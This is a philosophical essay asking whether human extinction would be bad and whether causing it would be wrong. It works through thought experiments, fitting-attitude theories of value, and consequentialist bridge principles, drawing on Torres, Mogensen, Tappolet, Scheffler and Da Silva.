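# Would human extinction be bad, and would it be wrong? Whether the two questions can be assessed separately

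## Two questions about human extinction

Philosophers paid little attention to human extinction until recently. Those who now write about it ask two kinds of moral question. The first is whether extinction would be a bad outcome, and if so, how bad. The second is whether people would act wrongly by causing it or letting it happen. Writers often move from one question to the other within a sentence, as if answering one also answered the other.

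Suppose a state laboratory builds an unusually lethal pathogen, which escapes and kills every human being within a year. More than eight billion people die early, most of them in fear and pain. No children come after them, the sciences and the arts stop, and the animals that the pathogen cannot infect live on. These facts describe an outcome, and they bear on how bad the extinction is. One can also describe the same event as something people did. The director approved the work after her engineers told her that the seals leaked, and the inspectors saw the fault and kept quiet. These facts bear on whether anybody acted wrongly.

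An asteroid that nobody could have foreseen might cause the same deaths and leave the same empty world as the pathogen. If only these count towards badness, the two extinctions are equally bad, but nobody has done wrong in the asteroid case. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, guesses that most people would think extinction obviously "extremely bad (or wrong, depending on its cause)". She is right to make wrongness depend on the cause, since it requires somebody whose conduct can be judged. That somebody need not have killed anyone. We could also judge a space agency that saw the asteroid ten years ahead and had a rocket that could deflect it, but didn't launch it.

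Philosophers call questions of the first kind evaluative and questions of the second kind deontic. Christine Tappolet, in *The normativity of evaluative concepts*, traces "deontic" to the Greek *deon*, that which is binding. The evaluative concepts of good and bad, better and worse, apply to almost anything, including people, objects, states of affairs and acts. The deontic concepts of right and wrong, permissible, forbidden and obligatory, apply chiefly to what agents do. The director's approval is an act, so it can be both a bad decision and a wrong one.

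"Deontic" is easy to confuse with "deontological". Deontology is one family of answers to deontic questions. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, give rival answers to the same questions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains. The corresponding evaluative term is "axiology", which means a theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse.

In July 2021, Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of thinking about extinction, announced a survey covering both questions in *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Torres asked there whether extinction would be good, bad or in some sense neutral, and whether causing or allowing it would be right or wrong, permissible or not. The survey had about fifty questions and was open to students as well as professors. Its results do not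 seem to have been published, because the publication list in Torres's curriculum vitae, which includes work forthcoming in 2026, has no paper that reports them.

In the discussion under the announcement, one reader objected to the statement that a world without humanity would "all things considered, be good". This could mean that such a world would be good in itself, or only that it would be better than a world with people in it. Somebody could accept the second claim and reject the first. Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, avoids this ambiguity by making the question comparative. He asks which is better among possible histories of the world that share our actual past but differ in whether humanity dies out by a certain date. He also counts every being whose interests matter morally, including animals, so "bad" does not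 just mean "bad for people".

### What counts as extinction

Replying to readers of Daily Nous, Torres explained that most of the survey concerned "terminal extinction", in which the population falls to zero, it stays there for ever, and we leave no successors. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, later used "terminal extinction" to mean only that the species has gone for ever, and "final extinction" to mean that it has also left no successors. Here, "extinction" will mean the strict case, in which no member of *Homo sapiens* is left and nothing succeeds us.

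Other writers define human extinction differently. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and on that definition a machine that killed and replaced us might count as humanity's continuation. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but with billions of minds running on computers, all derived from scans of human brains, and doubts that this is what people fear when they fear extinction. Successors of either sort could change the answers to both questions at once, because they might make the outcome less bad and would give whoever built them a defence that the laboratory director lacks.

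Finneron-Burns, by contrast, thinks the survival of humanity requires more than the survival of the species. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, if a catastrophe left one man and one woman who could feed themselves but not rebuild the population, humanity would have ended even though *Homo sapiens* still existed. She also observes that many authors include their reasons for valuing humanity in their definition of it. That is a good reason to keep the definition plain, because if flourishing is part of what "humanity" means, the claim that humanity's survival is good is partly true by definition.

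### Torres's three families of view

In 2025 Torres asked whether human extinction would be bad if it were caused by an artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The framework also applies to other causes of extinction. It starts from what Torres calls the consensus view, that human extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it made people suffer or killed them early against their will. Nearly everyone can accept this view, including most of those who would like humanity to die out.

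Disagreement starts with a distinction between Going Extinct, the process or event by which humanity ends, and Being Extinct, the lasting state in which it no longer exists. This distinction is modeled on the difference between dying and being dead. A person may dread the pain of dying but be indifferent to no longer existing, or may dread both.

Torres pictures the dispute as a graph of a catastrophe that spreads over a week. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows how bad the situation is. If we assume for simplicity that each death adds the same amount of badness, the graph is a rising straight line. Let *h* be the badness of one death and the suffering that goes with it, and *N* the number of people alive at the start. After *d* deaths, the badness is *h* × *d*. All parties except a few fringe groups accept this. Their disagreement begins when *d* reaches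 *N* and the last person dies.

| Family of view | The line at 100% | Badness after a violent end | Badness if everyone freely stops having children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | levels off | *hN* | 0 |
| Further-loss | jumps | *hN* + *L* | *L* |
| Pro-extinctionism | falls | *hN* − *G* | −*G*, an improvement |

An equivalence view replaces the "at least" in the consensus view with "only". It holds that extinction is exactly as bad as Going Extinct, and that Being Extinct adds nothing. One common argument for this is that nobody would be around to suffer from Being Extinct. On this view, extinction raises no moral problem of its own, since the word only marks the largest possible number of casualties, and there would be nothing to regret if people chose to remain childless. Torres holds a view of this kind, with some qualifications, and insists that it makes a violent extinction no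 less horrendous.

Further-loss theorists think Being Extinct is also bad, by the amount *L* in the table. Depending on the theorist, *L* may be the lost happiness of all the people who would have lived, the sciences and arts left unfinished, or the disappearance of what may be the only creatures in the universe able to act on moral reasons. Derek Parfit thought *L* so large that the difference between 99% and 100% of humanity dying matters far more than the difference between peace and 99% dying. On any version, *L* remains even when *h* is zero, so a painless and voluntary end could still be a disaster.

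Pro-extinctionists hold that Being Extinct would be better than carrying on because it would end human suffering, or the damage people do to other living things. This gain is *G* in the table. Most of them still regard *hN* as terrible and oppose any killing. They also need not think the result would be good. Simon Knutsson, for example, calls an empty world the best possible one but declines to call it good.

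The vertical axis measures only badness. If the leaking laboratory and the unseen asteroid kill the same number of people in the same way, they produce the same line, which doesn't show whether anybody did wrong. Torres also recognizes deontic positions. Among equivalence views, the 2025 article mentions one based on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. This theory lets us judge conduct without ranking outcomes. However, "[f]or the sake of simplicity", the article deals "primarily" with whether extinction by superintelligence would be good or bad, rather than right or wrong.

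Torres gives only simplicity as a reason for separating the two questions. Torres does not claim that the answers are independent, and the article does not keep the questions separate throughout. The phrase "bad (or wrong)" comes up several times, once in the argument that if nobody is left, nobody is harmed, and so there can be nothing bad (or wrong) about Being Extinct. This argument combines two inferences from the absence of harm, one to the absence of badness and the other to the absence of wrongdoing, and a person might accept either and reject the other. For example, someone might regret an empty universe without thinking that anybody had been wronged. Someone else might think that a last generation that lets its ancestors' projects lapse has broken faith with them, yet leaves the world no worse.

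### What "separately" can mean

Whether the simplification does any harm depends on what it means to call the two questions separate. It could mean three different things, which are easy to confuse.

The questions are separate in meaning if a person can understand "bad" without understanding "wrong", and vice versa. Tappolet discusses this as a matter of conceptual priority, which concerns whether having one kind of concept requires having the other. If "bad" meant "such that one ought to prevent it", nobody could understand the evaluative question of whether extinction would be bad without already understanding the deontic concept "ought".

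The two questions are separate in truth if the answer to one does not determine the answer to the other. In the laboratory case, the non-moral facts include what the director knew, what else she could have done, and what would have followed. If all the non-moral facts, together with how good or bad each result would have been, leave only one possible answer to whether she acted wrongly, the two questions are not separate in truth. Whether facts of one kind are more basic than facts of the other, and whether they explain them, are also issues about separateness in truth, and Tappolet distinguishes both from conceptual priority.

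Two claims can differ in meaning even if one is never true without the other. For example, one can understand "triangle with equal sides" without thinking about equal angles, yet every flat triangle with equal sides also has equal angles. PhilPapers' *values and norms*, an entry in an online index of philosophy, likewise distinguishes the debate over definitions from the debate over whether the good determines the right. W. D. Ross denied that it always does. He held that the duty to keep a promise does not depend on the good that keeping it brings about, and one can assess that claim without first settling what "good" means.

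Last, the questions are separate in inquiry if someone can study one while leaving the other aside. Torres set out to do this, and Mogensen's work is a precedent. Mogensen assumes that axiology has some bearing on what we ought to do, without assuming that nothing else does. He then puts aside the deontic questions that are independent of his ranking of outcomes, and even those "downstream" from it, which the ranking helps to settle.

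He can do so because it may be possible to study two questions separately even when the answer to one determines the answer to the other. Suppose the space agency's staff accept a single rule, that one must always bring about the best available outcome. They appoint a panel to compare a future with people in it to a future without. The panel can debate happiness, misery, art and animals without asking what the agency must do. But if it finds that the future with people is better, the rule requires the agency to launch the rocket, so the answer to the evaluative question also settles the deontic one.

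The arrangement does not work in reverse under that rule, because nobody could find out whether the agency must launch without first learning which future is better. It can work under a different rule. If there is a flat prohibition on killing, the laboratory director may not release her pathogen on purpose, and she can know this while the panel is still arguing. So it matters which question a writer proposes to set aside and how that writer thinks the two are connected.

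Even the panel's year of undisturbed work rests on the assumption that whether a death is wrongful doesn't affect how bad it is. Some people think that eight billion murders make the world worse than eight billion deaths by asteroid, even if the pain and lost years are equal, because they are murders. If they are right, *h* in the table is larger for a wrongful death than for an accidental one, and nobody can draw even the rising part of Torres's line without first deciding which deaths were wrongful.

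## How "bad" and "wrong" differ, and whether one can be defined by the other

Even if eight billion murders are worse than eight billion accidental deaths, "bad" and "wrong" need not mean the same thing. Tappolet compares how people use the two concepts to find out how far apart they are. Concepts within each family are closely linked. If extinction would be bad, it would be neither good nor indifferent. If releasing the pathogen is forbidden, then releasing it is not permissible and the director has an obligation not to do it. Anyone who failed to see this would not have understood the words.

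Claims using words like "bad" do not so easily imply claims using words like "wrong", or the reverse. G. E. Moore held that one must do an act if and only if it has the best consequences. Tappolet allows that this may be true, but it is not a truism, since people who understand all the words in it still dispute it.

### Degrees

One bad thing can be worse than another, as an epidemic that kills five billion people is worse than one that kills four billion. Torres's graph depends on such comparisons. Deontic concepts, such as "obligatory" and "forbidden", do not seem to come in degrees. As Hume noted, we do not say that one act is more obligatory than another. According to Tappolet, this is because deontic concepts apply mainly to acts, and one either acts or does not. The director, for example, must either release her pathogen or not, so learning that the release is somewhat forbidden would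 not help her decide.

Killing seems more strictly forbidden than lying, since somebody who has to choose between them ought to lie. Tappolet replies that this only shows which prohibition has priority when one cannot obey both, and that priority is not a matter of degree. Her reply is less convincing for wrongs already committed, since most of us would call a massacre a graver wrong than a theft. But she could say that "graver" ranks the two acts by how bad they are, and that badness comes in degrees even if duty does not.

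If she is right, a graph of wrongness could not have the same shape as Torres's graph. Suppose the director believes that her pathogen will kill 99% of humanity, and is therefore forbidden to release it. She then learns that it will kill everyone. A further-loss theorist will say that the outcome is now much worse, but the release cannot become more forbidden. The further loss may still be a second reason for the same prohibition, and it may change what others must sacrifice to stop her. Perhaps a government may break a treaty to prevent extinction, but not to prevent an ordinary epidemic. So the claim that total extinction would be "more wrong" than near-extinction must be restated in terms like these before anyone can assess it.

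### Range, ability and conflict

An asteroid impact can be bad but not wrong, because asteroids have no will and no alternatives. Deontic concepts, such as "wrong" and "ought", apply to acts and to anything else people control at least indirectly, including some beliefs and emotions. For example, we can say that an inspector ought not to have believed that a seal was sound.

The principle that "ought" implies "can" limits what can be wrong, but not what can be bad. If the space agency had no rocket, it would have no duty to deflect the asteroid, but the deaths and the empty world would be just as bad. (The agency may have had an earlier duty to build a rocket, in which case it did wrong then.) An outcome can also be good even if it is impossible. It might be good for humanity to outlast the stars, but if that is physically impossible, nobody does wrong by failing to bring it about.

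The two kinds of judgment also combine differently. If I ought to do one thing and ought to do another, it seems to follow that I ought to do both, a principle called agglomeration. Bernard Williams suggested that the parallel principle for "good" is implausible. In Tappolet's example, it might be good to marry Pierre and good to marry Paul, but a nightmare to marry both. Similarly, if an epidemic had two antidotes that each worked alone but killed when combined, giving everyone either one would be good, but giving everyone both would be a catastrophe.

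Agglomeration and "ought implies can" together turn some conflicts of duty into contradictions. Suppose two approaching asteroids will each destroy a different continent, and the agency has only one rocket.

1. The agency ought to deflect the first asteroid.
2. The agency ought to deflect the second asteroid.
3. So it ought to deflect both (by agglomeration).
4. So it can deflect both (because "ought" implies "can").
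5. But it cannot, since it has one rocket.

At least one of the argument's assumptions must be rejected, and some philosophers conclude that duties never really conflict once everything is taken into account. The argument fails if we replace "ought to" with "it would be good to", because steps 3 and 4 no longer follow. Somebody can therefore believe, without contradiction, that it would be good if humanity survived, for the sake of its art, and also good if it vanished, for the sake of the animals. But the person at the launch button cannot accept both "you ought to launch" and "you ought not to".

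### What ought to be

One use of "ought" does not fit this division. "There ought to be people a thousand years from now" may mean that somebody has a duty to see to it, or only that it would be best if there were. Ralph Wedgwood calls the second use the "ought" of general desirability. His example is "Milton ought to be alive", which does not imply that anyone failed in a duty to Milton. If an asteroid that nobody could have foreseen killed everyone, a visitor from elsewhere might say in this sense that humanity ought to have survived.

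Tappolet questions whether this "ought to be" is really deontic. It applies to states of affairs and needs no agent. It may not even require that the state be possible. If the best of all worlds ought to be, and a world where 2 + 2 made 5 would be better because we could feed more people, then a logically impossible world ought to be. She suggests that something ought to be if and only if it is the best, which would make "ought to be" an evaluative term even though it sounds like a duty.

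It also leaves open what anybody should do. Perhaps there ought to be world peace, but most people can do almost nothing to bring it about. Getting from what ought to be to what somebody ought to do requires a bridge principle, which must at least add that the person is able to do it. Writers on extinction can easily miss this step. Someone who shows that survival would be best, concludes that humanity ought to survive, and then blames people for not helping has shifted from one sense of "ought" to another.

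### Are both kinds of judgment commands?

Some philosophers thought the contrast superficial. Rudolf Carnap wrote in 1935 that a value statement is a command in misleading grammar. On this view, "Killing is bad" and "Do not kill" differ only in wording, and neither is true or false. R. M. Hare acknowledged in 1952 that "good" behaves differently from "right" and "ought" in some ways, but he held that one can replace statements containing "good" with statements containing "ought", and put those into the imperative. If Carnap and Hare were right, asking whether extinction would be bad and asking whether it would be wrong to cause it would both be ways of asking what to prescribe.

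An asteroid impact is a difficulty for the view that calling something bad is giving an order. "The impact was bad" cannot be an order to the asteroid, and if nobody could have prevented the impact, it is not a sensible order to anyone else. Defenders of the view could answer that it is a general order to choose against such impacts, addressed to anyone who ever has the choice. Judgments about which of two outcomes is worse would then be orders about which to choose. But a complete set of such orders amounts to a ranking of outcomes, and whoever issues it still has to decide whether people may kill an innocent person to avoid an outcome that ranks low. So the distinction between evaluative and deontic questions remains even if both are expressed as commands.

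Tappolet concludes that we use evaluative concepts to describe and compare things, and deontic concepts to reach a verdict on what to do. She finds many connections between them but doubts that either is more basic, and agrees with Wedgwood, who compares them roughly to "possible" and "necessary". If this comparison is sound, the concepts are distinct but not wholly independent. Someone who called extinction bad but saw nothing in it to regret or avoid would have a poor grasp of "bad", just as someone with no idea of necessity would have a poor grasp of possibility.

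### Defining "bad" by what it is fitting to feel

Evaluative concepts have closer ties to emotion than deontic ones do. "Admirable" comes from "admire" and "contemptible" from "contempt", but no particular emotion corresponds to "obligatory". Fitting-attitude accounts of value build on these ties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, they hold that a person is admirable because it is fitting to admire them, meaning that they merit admiration. Many supporters extend this to value in general and say that a thing is good because it is fitting to favour it. An older version of the entry quotes A. C. Ewing, who treated "bad" in the same way, as the fitting object of an "anti attitude" such as dislike, disapproval or avoidance.

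We can restate Torres's three families of view in these terms. Supporters of all three can agree that dread is a fitting response to Going Extinct if the process is violent. Equivalence theorists think the fitting response to Being Extinct is indifference. Further-loss theorists think we should dread or regret Being Extinct too, and pro-extinctionists think we should prefer it to humanity's continued existence.

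Scanlon's version, the "buck-passing" account, uses reasons where others use fittingness. To call something valuable is to say that it has other properties that give people reasons to behave in certain ways towards it. The account gets its name because those properties, rather than value itself, provide the reasons. Someone might list what would be lost in an extinction, such as billions of lives, every future child and the unfinished sciences, and then add that it would also be bad. On Scanlon's account, she would only be saying that the list contains reasons, not adding another one. Some philosophers who otherwise agree with him say that badness is itself a reason, but a derivative one that adds no weight to the others.

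Both accounts define "bad" in terms of another normative idea, either fittingness or reasons, and not in terms of "wrong". According to PhilPapers, the normative terms in such a definition need not be moral. It is fitting to dread the asteroid, and everybody has reason to hope that it misses, although nobody will have done wrong if it hits. Even a reason to act is much weaker than a duty. A retired engineer has some reason to spend her savings on a private search for asteroids, but she does no wrong by going on holiday instead. Sidgwick's early version is closer to deontic language, since it uses the idea of responses that people ought to have. But that "ought" applies to feelings, and perhaps everyone ought to regret an event that no one had a duty to prevent.

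So even if one of these accounts gives the meaning of "bad", a person can understand the question of whether extinction would be bad without the concept of wrongness, though she does need the concept of a reason or of a fitting response. Many recent supporters claim only that facts about value hold because of facts about fitting responses, not that this is what "bad" means.

Critics think the fitting attitude analysis gets the explanation backwards. In their view, it is fitting to dread extinction because extinction would be bad. Orsi and Garcia (2021), in *The explanatory objection to the fitting attitude analysis of value*, argue that value and fittingness have different explanations. Whether an attitude fits its object depends partly on what the attitude is like, and it is hard to see how facts about dread could help explain why extinction would be bad. Supporters answer that their theory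 needs fewer basic kinds of fact. Without it, they argue, we would need one kind for what is shameful, another for what is lovable, and so on for every other evaluative term.

A better-known objection is that there can be reasons of the wrong kind for valuing something. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Roger Crisp, a demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud. This seems to give you an excellent reason to value the mud, but the mud is still worthless. Similarly, somebody might argue that we should dread extinction because dread makes governments careful. That may be a good reason to cultivate the feeling, but it has no bearing on how bad extinction would be. One response is that the demon's threat is a reason to want or try to value the mud, but not a reason to value it. Another is to define value by which attitudes are fitting, since the threat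 makes valuing the mud useful but not fitting. Some philosophers find this definition uninformative because they have no independent grasp of what "fitting" means.

### Worlds with nobody to respond

If to be bad is to merit a certain response, worlds in which nobody can respond are a problem. Krister Bykvist (2009) argued in *No Good Fit* that some good states of affairs are never fitting to favour, because favouring them is logically impossible or irrational. His main example is a state with happy egrets but no past, present or future agents. Francesco Orsi sets out the argument in *Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods*. The egrets' happiness seems good, but it is hard to find a way of favouring this state that could be fitting.

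If favouring a state means intentionally bringing it about, nobody could favour this one, because it contains no agents and anyone who brought it about would be an agent. If favouring means trying to bring the state about, or being disposed to choose it, then favouring this one cannot be fitting, because it cannot be fitting to aim at something no one can achieve. Favouring could also mean taking pleasure in the belief that the state obtains. For this version, Bykvist changes the example to a world with no past, present or future believers. Anyone who believed they were in such a world would make the belief false by holding it.

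Bykvist's examples exclude past agents and believers as well as present ones, but a world where humanity has died out once had many of both. The examples are therefore a less serious problem than they first seem for the idea that Being Extinct is bad, even though nobody is left to regret it.

| Way of favouring or disfavouring | World that never has agents or believers | World in which humanity dies out |
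|---|---|---|
| Bringing it about intentionally | Impossible | Possible: someone could release a pathogen |
| Aiming at it, or being disposed to choose it | Not fitting, since nobody could achieve it | Possible |
| Pleasure or displeasure that involves believing in it | Irrational, since the belief refutes itself | Possible: one can believe that people will be gone by the year 3000 |
| Pleasure or displeasure in merely contemplating it | Possible from another world | Possible |

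A fitting attitude need not occur at the same time as its object. We can fittingly regret the Punic Wars, which ended more than two thousand years ago, and there seems to be no reason why we cannot fittingly dread something equally far in the future. This is a reply to the objection that these attitudes come too early, because people can dread Being Extinct only before it begins, whereas its badness, if it is bad, comes afterwards.

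Jonathan Dancy's example of a solitary evil comes closer to extinction. Somebody without friends or relatives dies suddenly, far from any possible help. Dancy thinks this is bad even if nobody has reason to grieve. The last human might die this way. Orsi replies that we can fittingly feel displeasure when we consider the case, even though we cannot belong to the world Dancy describes without making the death less solitary. Contemplating a state does not require believing that it is actual, so the person contemplating it need not belong to the same possible world. Orsi gives the same answer about the egrets, and Bykvist concedes that attitudes of this kind escape his first argument.

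We seldom need such an elaborate answer for extinction, because we are in the world whose future we are judging. We need it for the more sweeping claim that it would have been better if there had never been any people, which someone may make if they think that pain outweighs the good in any possible life. They are comparing our history with one without humans. If that history contains no other agents either, it is one of Bykvist's worlds, and we can only contemplate it from outside.

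The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a counterfactual answer, on which the egrets' happiness is good because it would merit favour if anyone were there to give it. The same answer covers events after our extinction that no human being ever thought about, such as a forest fire that kills a herd of deer. It works less well for Andrew Reisner's case of a thing that has value only as long as nobody in its world values it. If someone were there to value it, it would lose its value and so would not merit favour.

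Contemplation has a problem of its own, which Bykvist calls the distance problem. How strongly it is fitting to feel about something depends on our relation to it, but its value does not. It seems fitting to be more upset by 100 actual deaths yesterday than by 101 merely possible ones, though the 101 deaths would be worse. Similarly, a grandmother might fittingly dread an extinction that would kill her grandchildren more than one that would kill just as many strangers in three thousand years, but it doesn't follow that the earlier extinction would be worse.

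Orsi's solution is to ask what it would be fitting to feel behind a veil of ignorance. His veil is unusual in that the grandmother can still know which children are hers and when they live, but must treat those facts as if they did not count. This allows fitting attitudes to track value from no particular place or time. Orsi grants that more work is needed to decide which facts the veil should cover. If it covers dates, for example, an extinction cannot be less bad merely because it is far away in time.

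### Bad for whom, or bad as what?

In *Good and Evil* (1956), Peter Geach argued that claims of the form "extinction would be bad" are incomplete. He distinguished two kinds of adjective. "This is a red book" splits into "this is a book" and "this is red". "This is a big flea" does not split into "this is a flea" and "this is big". If it did, we could infer that a big flea is a big animal. Geach called adjectives like "big" attributive, and claimed that "good" and "bad" are always attributive. On his view, a knife can be good as a knife and a thief good as a thief, but nothing is simply good or bad.

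Nieswandt (2018) explains in *Peter Geach's Ethics* that this point about grammar led Geach to reject two major schools: non-natural realism, which treats goodness as a real property beyond the reach of natural science, and expressivism, which takes moral statements to express attitudes. Geach also applied the point to events. He held that Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism but a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him, and he thought it senseless to ask whether it was a good or bad event. He would presumably have said the same of human extinction.

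Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that calling something simply good is short for saying that it is good for someone or something. Christine Korsgaard defends a related view in *The Natural History of the Good* (2025). She claims that everything good must be good for someone, and that this is why it is good.

Going Extinct passes this test easily, since a violent end would be bad for eight billion people. It is not obvious whom Being Extinct would be bad for. A further-loss theorist might say it would be bad for people now alive, whose work would come to nothing, or for the dead, whose projects nobody would carry on. But many further-loss theorists mean that the empty world would be bad even if it were bad for nobody. If Thomson and Korsgaard are right, this claim is unintelligible. Pro-extinctionists face a similar question when they call an empty world better, though they can at least say it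 would be better for the animals.

The question of whether extinction would be wrong can still arise even if nothing is absolutely good or bad. According to Nomy Arpaly's (2013) review of his *Against Absolute Goodness*, Richard Kraut holds that there is neither absolute goodness nor absolute badness. He complains that doctors and judges who oppose euthanasia want to protect human life as a good thing without asking whom it is good for. Yet according to *What Justifies a Future with Humans in It?*, a *Bioethics* article, Kraut also defends a general obligation to populate the future with human beings until the universe makes this impossible. He appeals to a duty of beneficence and to the goods that human lives can contain. He still uses evaluative concepts, since beneficence requires some idea of what is good for people, but he reaches a conclusion about what people must do about extinction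 without calling it absolutely bad.

Those who want to keep the plain claim that extinction would be bad can still accept Geach's view that "bad" is attributive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* suggests that being simply good may just mean being a good state of affairs, as a good knife is a good member of its kind. "Extinction would be bad" then means that it would be a bad state of affairs. Geach might reply that we know what makes a knife good because we know what knives are for, whereas states of affairs are not for anything.

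Fitting-attitude accounts can supply the missing standard. On these accounts, a bad state of affairs is one that it is fitting for anyone to disfavour. Critics of plain goodness do not usually doubt that some responses are fitting and others are not, so they should be able to understand this definition. But this answer to Geach faces the same difficulties over wrong reasons and distance as fitting-attitude accounts do.

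"Bad" may work like "tall". *Value Theory* notes that a woman is tall if she is taller than enough others in some group, which the context usually supplies. On that reading, "extinction would be bad" means that it would be worse than enough of the alternatives, and we have to know which alternatives the speaker has in mind. Extinction next year might be worse than another million years of ordinary life but better than another million years of torture. Many philosophers object that such comparisons leave out whether a thing is good or bad in itself, but Mogensen's question requires only the comparison. On a fitting-attitude account, the question is which of two histories, one with the extinction and one without, it is fitting for anyone to prefer, leaving aside their own place in either. Someone may understand that question and answer that, apart from the suffering and early deaths on the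 way, it is fitting to be indifferent.

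## Deriving wrongness from badness

Many moral theories derive what people ought to do from how good or bad the results would be. Applying one requires a ranking of outcomes, a list of the agent's options, and a bridge principle for judging acts by that ranking. The space agency's staff used such a principle when they agreed that an agent must always bring about the best available outcome. Other bridge principles yield different verdicts from the same ranking.

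Suppose everyone now alive could jointly choose one of three futures. In A, humanity continues, and the present generation gives up a good deal to raise children and leave them a safe planet. In B, humanity also continues, but the present generation gives up less and later people are slightly worse off. In C, everyone freely decides to have no children, and the species dies out peacefully. The numbers below are invented.

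| Future | Well-being of people now alive | Well-being of people born later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| B | 15 | 80 | 95 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Treating a whole generation as one chooser is a simplification, since no couple could bring about C just by remaining childless.

### Four bridge principles

Let V(x) be the value of option x's outcome, which here is the total in the last column. Let S(y, x) be what the choosers would sacrifice by choosing y rather than x.

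| Principle | x is permissible if and only if | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising | V(x) ≥ V(y) for every available y | Only A is permissible |
| Satisficing | V(x) ≥ *t*, with *t* = 90 here | A and B are permissible |
| Scalar | No condition: x is better than y if V(x) > V(y) | A is best, then B, then C; nothing is forbidden |
| Prerogative | V(y) − V(x) ≤ M × S(y, x) for every better y, with M = 6 here | If A and C are the only options, both are permissible |

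Maximising is the most familiar of these, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to define consequentialism. It is also strict, since it makes choosing B wrong, just like choosing C, even though B gives humanity a future almost as good as A does.

Satisficers, such as Michael Slote, require only an outcome that is good enough. The ranking of outcomes doesn't determine where that threshold lies. Two satisficers could agree about how bad extinction by childlessness would be, yet one with a threshold of 90 would consider it wrong and one with a threshold of 20 would consider it permissible. Ben Bradley objected that satisficing also permits people to make things worse for no reason. If the generation were on course for A and somebody sabotaged it to get B, which is still above 90, the sabotage would be permissible even if it benefited nobody.

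Alastair Norcross and other scalar consequentialists draw no line between right and wrong acts. They say that C is 80 worse than A and 75 worse than B, and that there is no further fact about whether C is wrong. If they are right, a writer who discusses only whether extinction would be bad leaves out nothing important about the choice.

Samuel Scheffler proposed the prerogative in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He thought a morality that always demanded the best outcome would leave people too little room for their own lives, so he let them give extra weight to their own interests. Suppose the generation can choose only between A and C. C is worse than A by 80, but the choosers would have 5 under A and 20 under C, so choosing A would mean a loss of 15 for them. With a weight of 6, this loss counts as 15 × 6 = 90, which is more than 80, so C is permissible even though it is much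 worse.

This permission disappears if the future is large enough. If humanity would otherwise last for millions of years, C might fall short by 80 million instead of 80, while the sacrifice still counts as only 90. C would then be permissible only if the choosers could give their own interests more than five million times the usual weight. So a further-loss theorist who thinks the loss of the future is vast can accept a generous prerogative and still conclude that voluntary extinction would be wrong.

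The permission can also disappear if someone finds a way to continue that requires less sacrifice. If B is added to the original choice between A and C, C becomes forbidden, because it falls 75 short of B, while choosing B would require a sacrifice of only 5 from the choosers, which counts as 30. Neither C's value nor the gap between C and A has changed. Anyone using Scheffler's principle therefore has to know what the alternatives are and who would make the sacrifices they require, as well as how bad extinction would be.

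### Sidgwick and Narveson

Two people can also share a bridge principle and reach opposite verdicts because they rank the outcomes differently. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". He reasoned that we ought to produce as much happiness as possible, and that such a refusal would prevent all the happiness of later generations. In the example, he would compare 100 with 20 and condemn C.

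Jan Narveson, who wrote about future generations in the 1960s and 1970s, also derived duties from effects on well-being. But he thought that an act could be good or bad only because of its effects on people, and that nobody loses anything by never being born. He saw nothing bad in the result if everyone chose to remain childless, so he concluded that humanity has no duty to perpetuate itself. On this view, the 95 units in A that belong to people born later are no reason to create those people. The choice between A and C depends on the well-being of the present generation, which would have 5 units in A and 20 in C.

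Combined with the maximising principle, this ranking makes C obligatory, not just permissible. That is stronger than Narveson's own conclusion, and it follows only because having children leaves the people now alive worse off on balance in the example. Most parents want their children, and if A were better than C for the people now alive, the same principle would require them to keep having children. Whether Narveson was right that uncreated people are no loss is a separate dispute.

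We can't tell what someone thinks of an outcome from whether they think the conduct that led to it was wrong. Three people might all say that a generation may freely die out. The first agrees with Narveson that nothing is lost, the second thinks the loss is real but not large enough to override the parents' prerogative, and the third has a low threshold for what counts as a good enough outcome. If a survey covered only whether voluntary extinction would be wrong, all three would give the same answer, although two of them think it would make the world much worse.

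### When a gain makes up for the loss

If extinction is bad because of the well-being it prevents, a large enough gain elsewhere could make up for it. In *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, Da Silva (2015) defends this conclusion for most plausible forms of consequentialism. He first denies that extinction is bad in itself. He argues that non-existence has no intrinsic properties, and that extinction now would be preferable to a million years of lives not worth living. The second argument is weaker than he suggests, since extinction could be bad in itself and still be preferable to a million years of such lives.

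He also denies that extinction harms the people who would have lived, since they never exist. Following Jeff McMahan, he treats the missing lives as an impersonal loss, which makes the history of the world worse without being worse for those people. But if an impersonal loss is just a smaller quantity of well-being, extra well-being for the people now alive can cancel it.

Da Silva's main case is the Highest High. An intergalactic salesman offers a pill that will raise everyone alive to the highest possible level of flourishing but also make them infertile. He will make the offer only once, and only if everyone agrees to take the pill. They all agree, live blissfully, and then die together. If the alternative is a few more centuries of ordinary life followed by a natural extinction, Da Silva thinks the pill gives the better history, provided the bliss is great enough.

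The gain from the pill would have to be very great to outweigh a long future. Suppose we add up well-being, the population stays at its present size, and people live for 80 years. The population would then be replaced 12,500 times in a million years, so each person who took the pill would have to gain as much well-being as 12,500 ordinary lives contain. Da Silva admits that human bodies and minds probably cannot experience enough happiness to offset millions of years. He therefore imagines a pill that takes us beyond our present limits, to a bliss much greater than that of hundreds of long lives. If each person gained the well-being of 300 ordinary lives, that would offset the loss of only 24,000 years. If we rank histories by average well-being instead, the length of the future matters much less, because adding more ordinary lives does little to raise the average.

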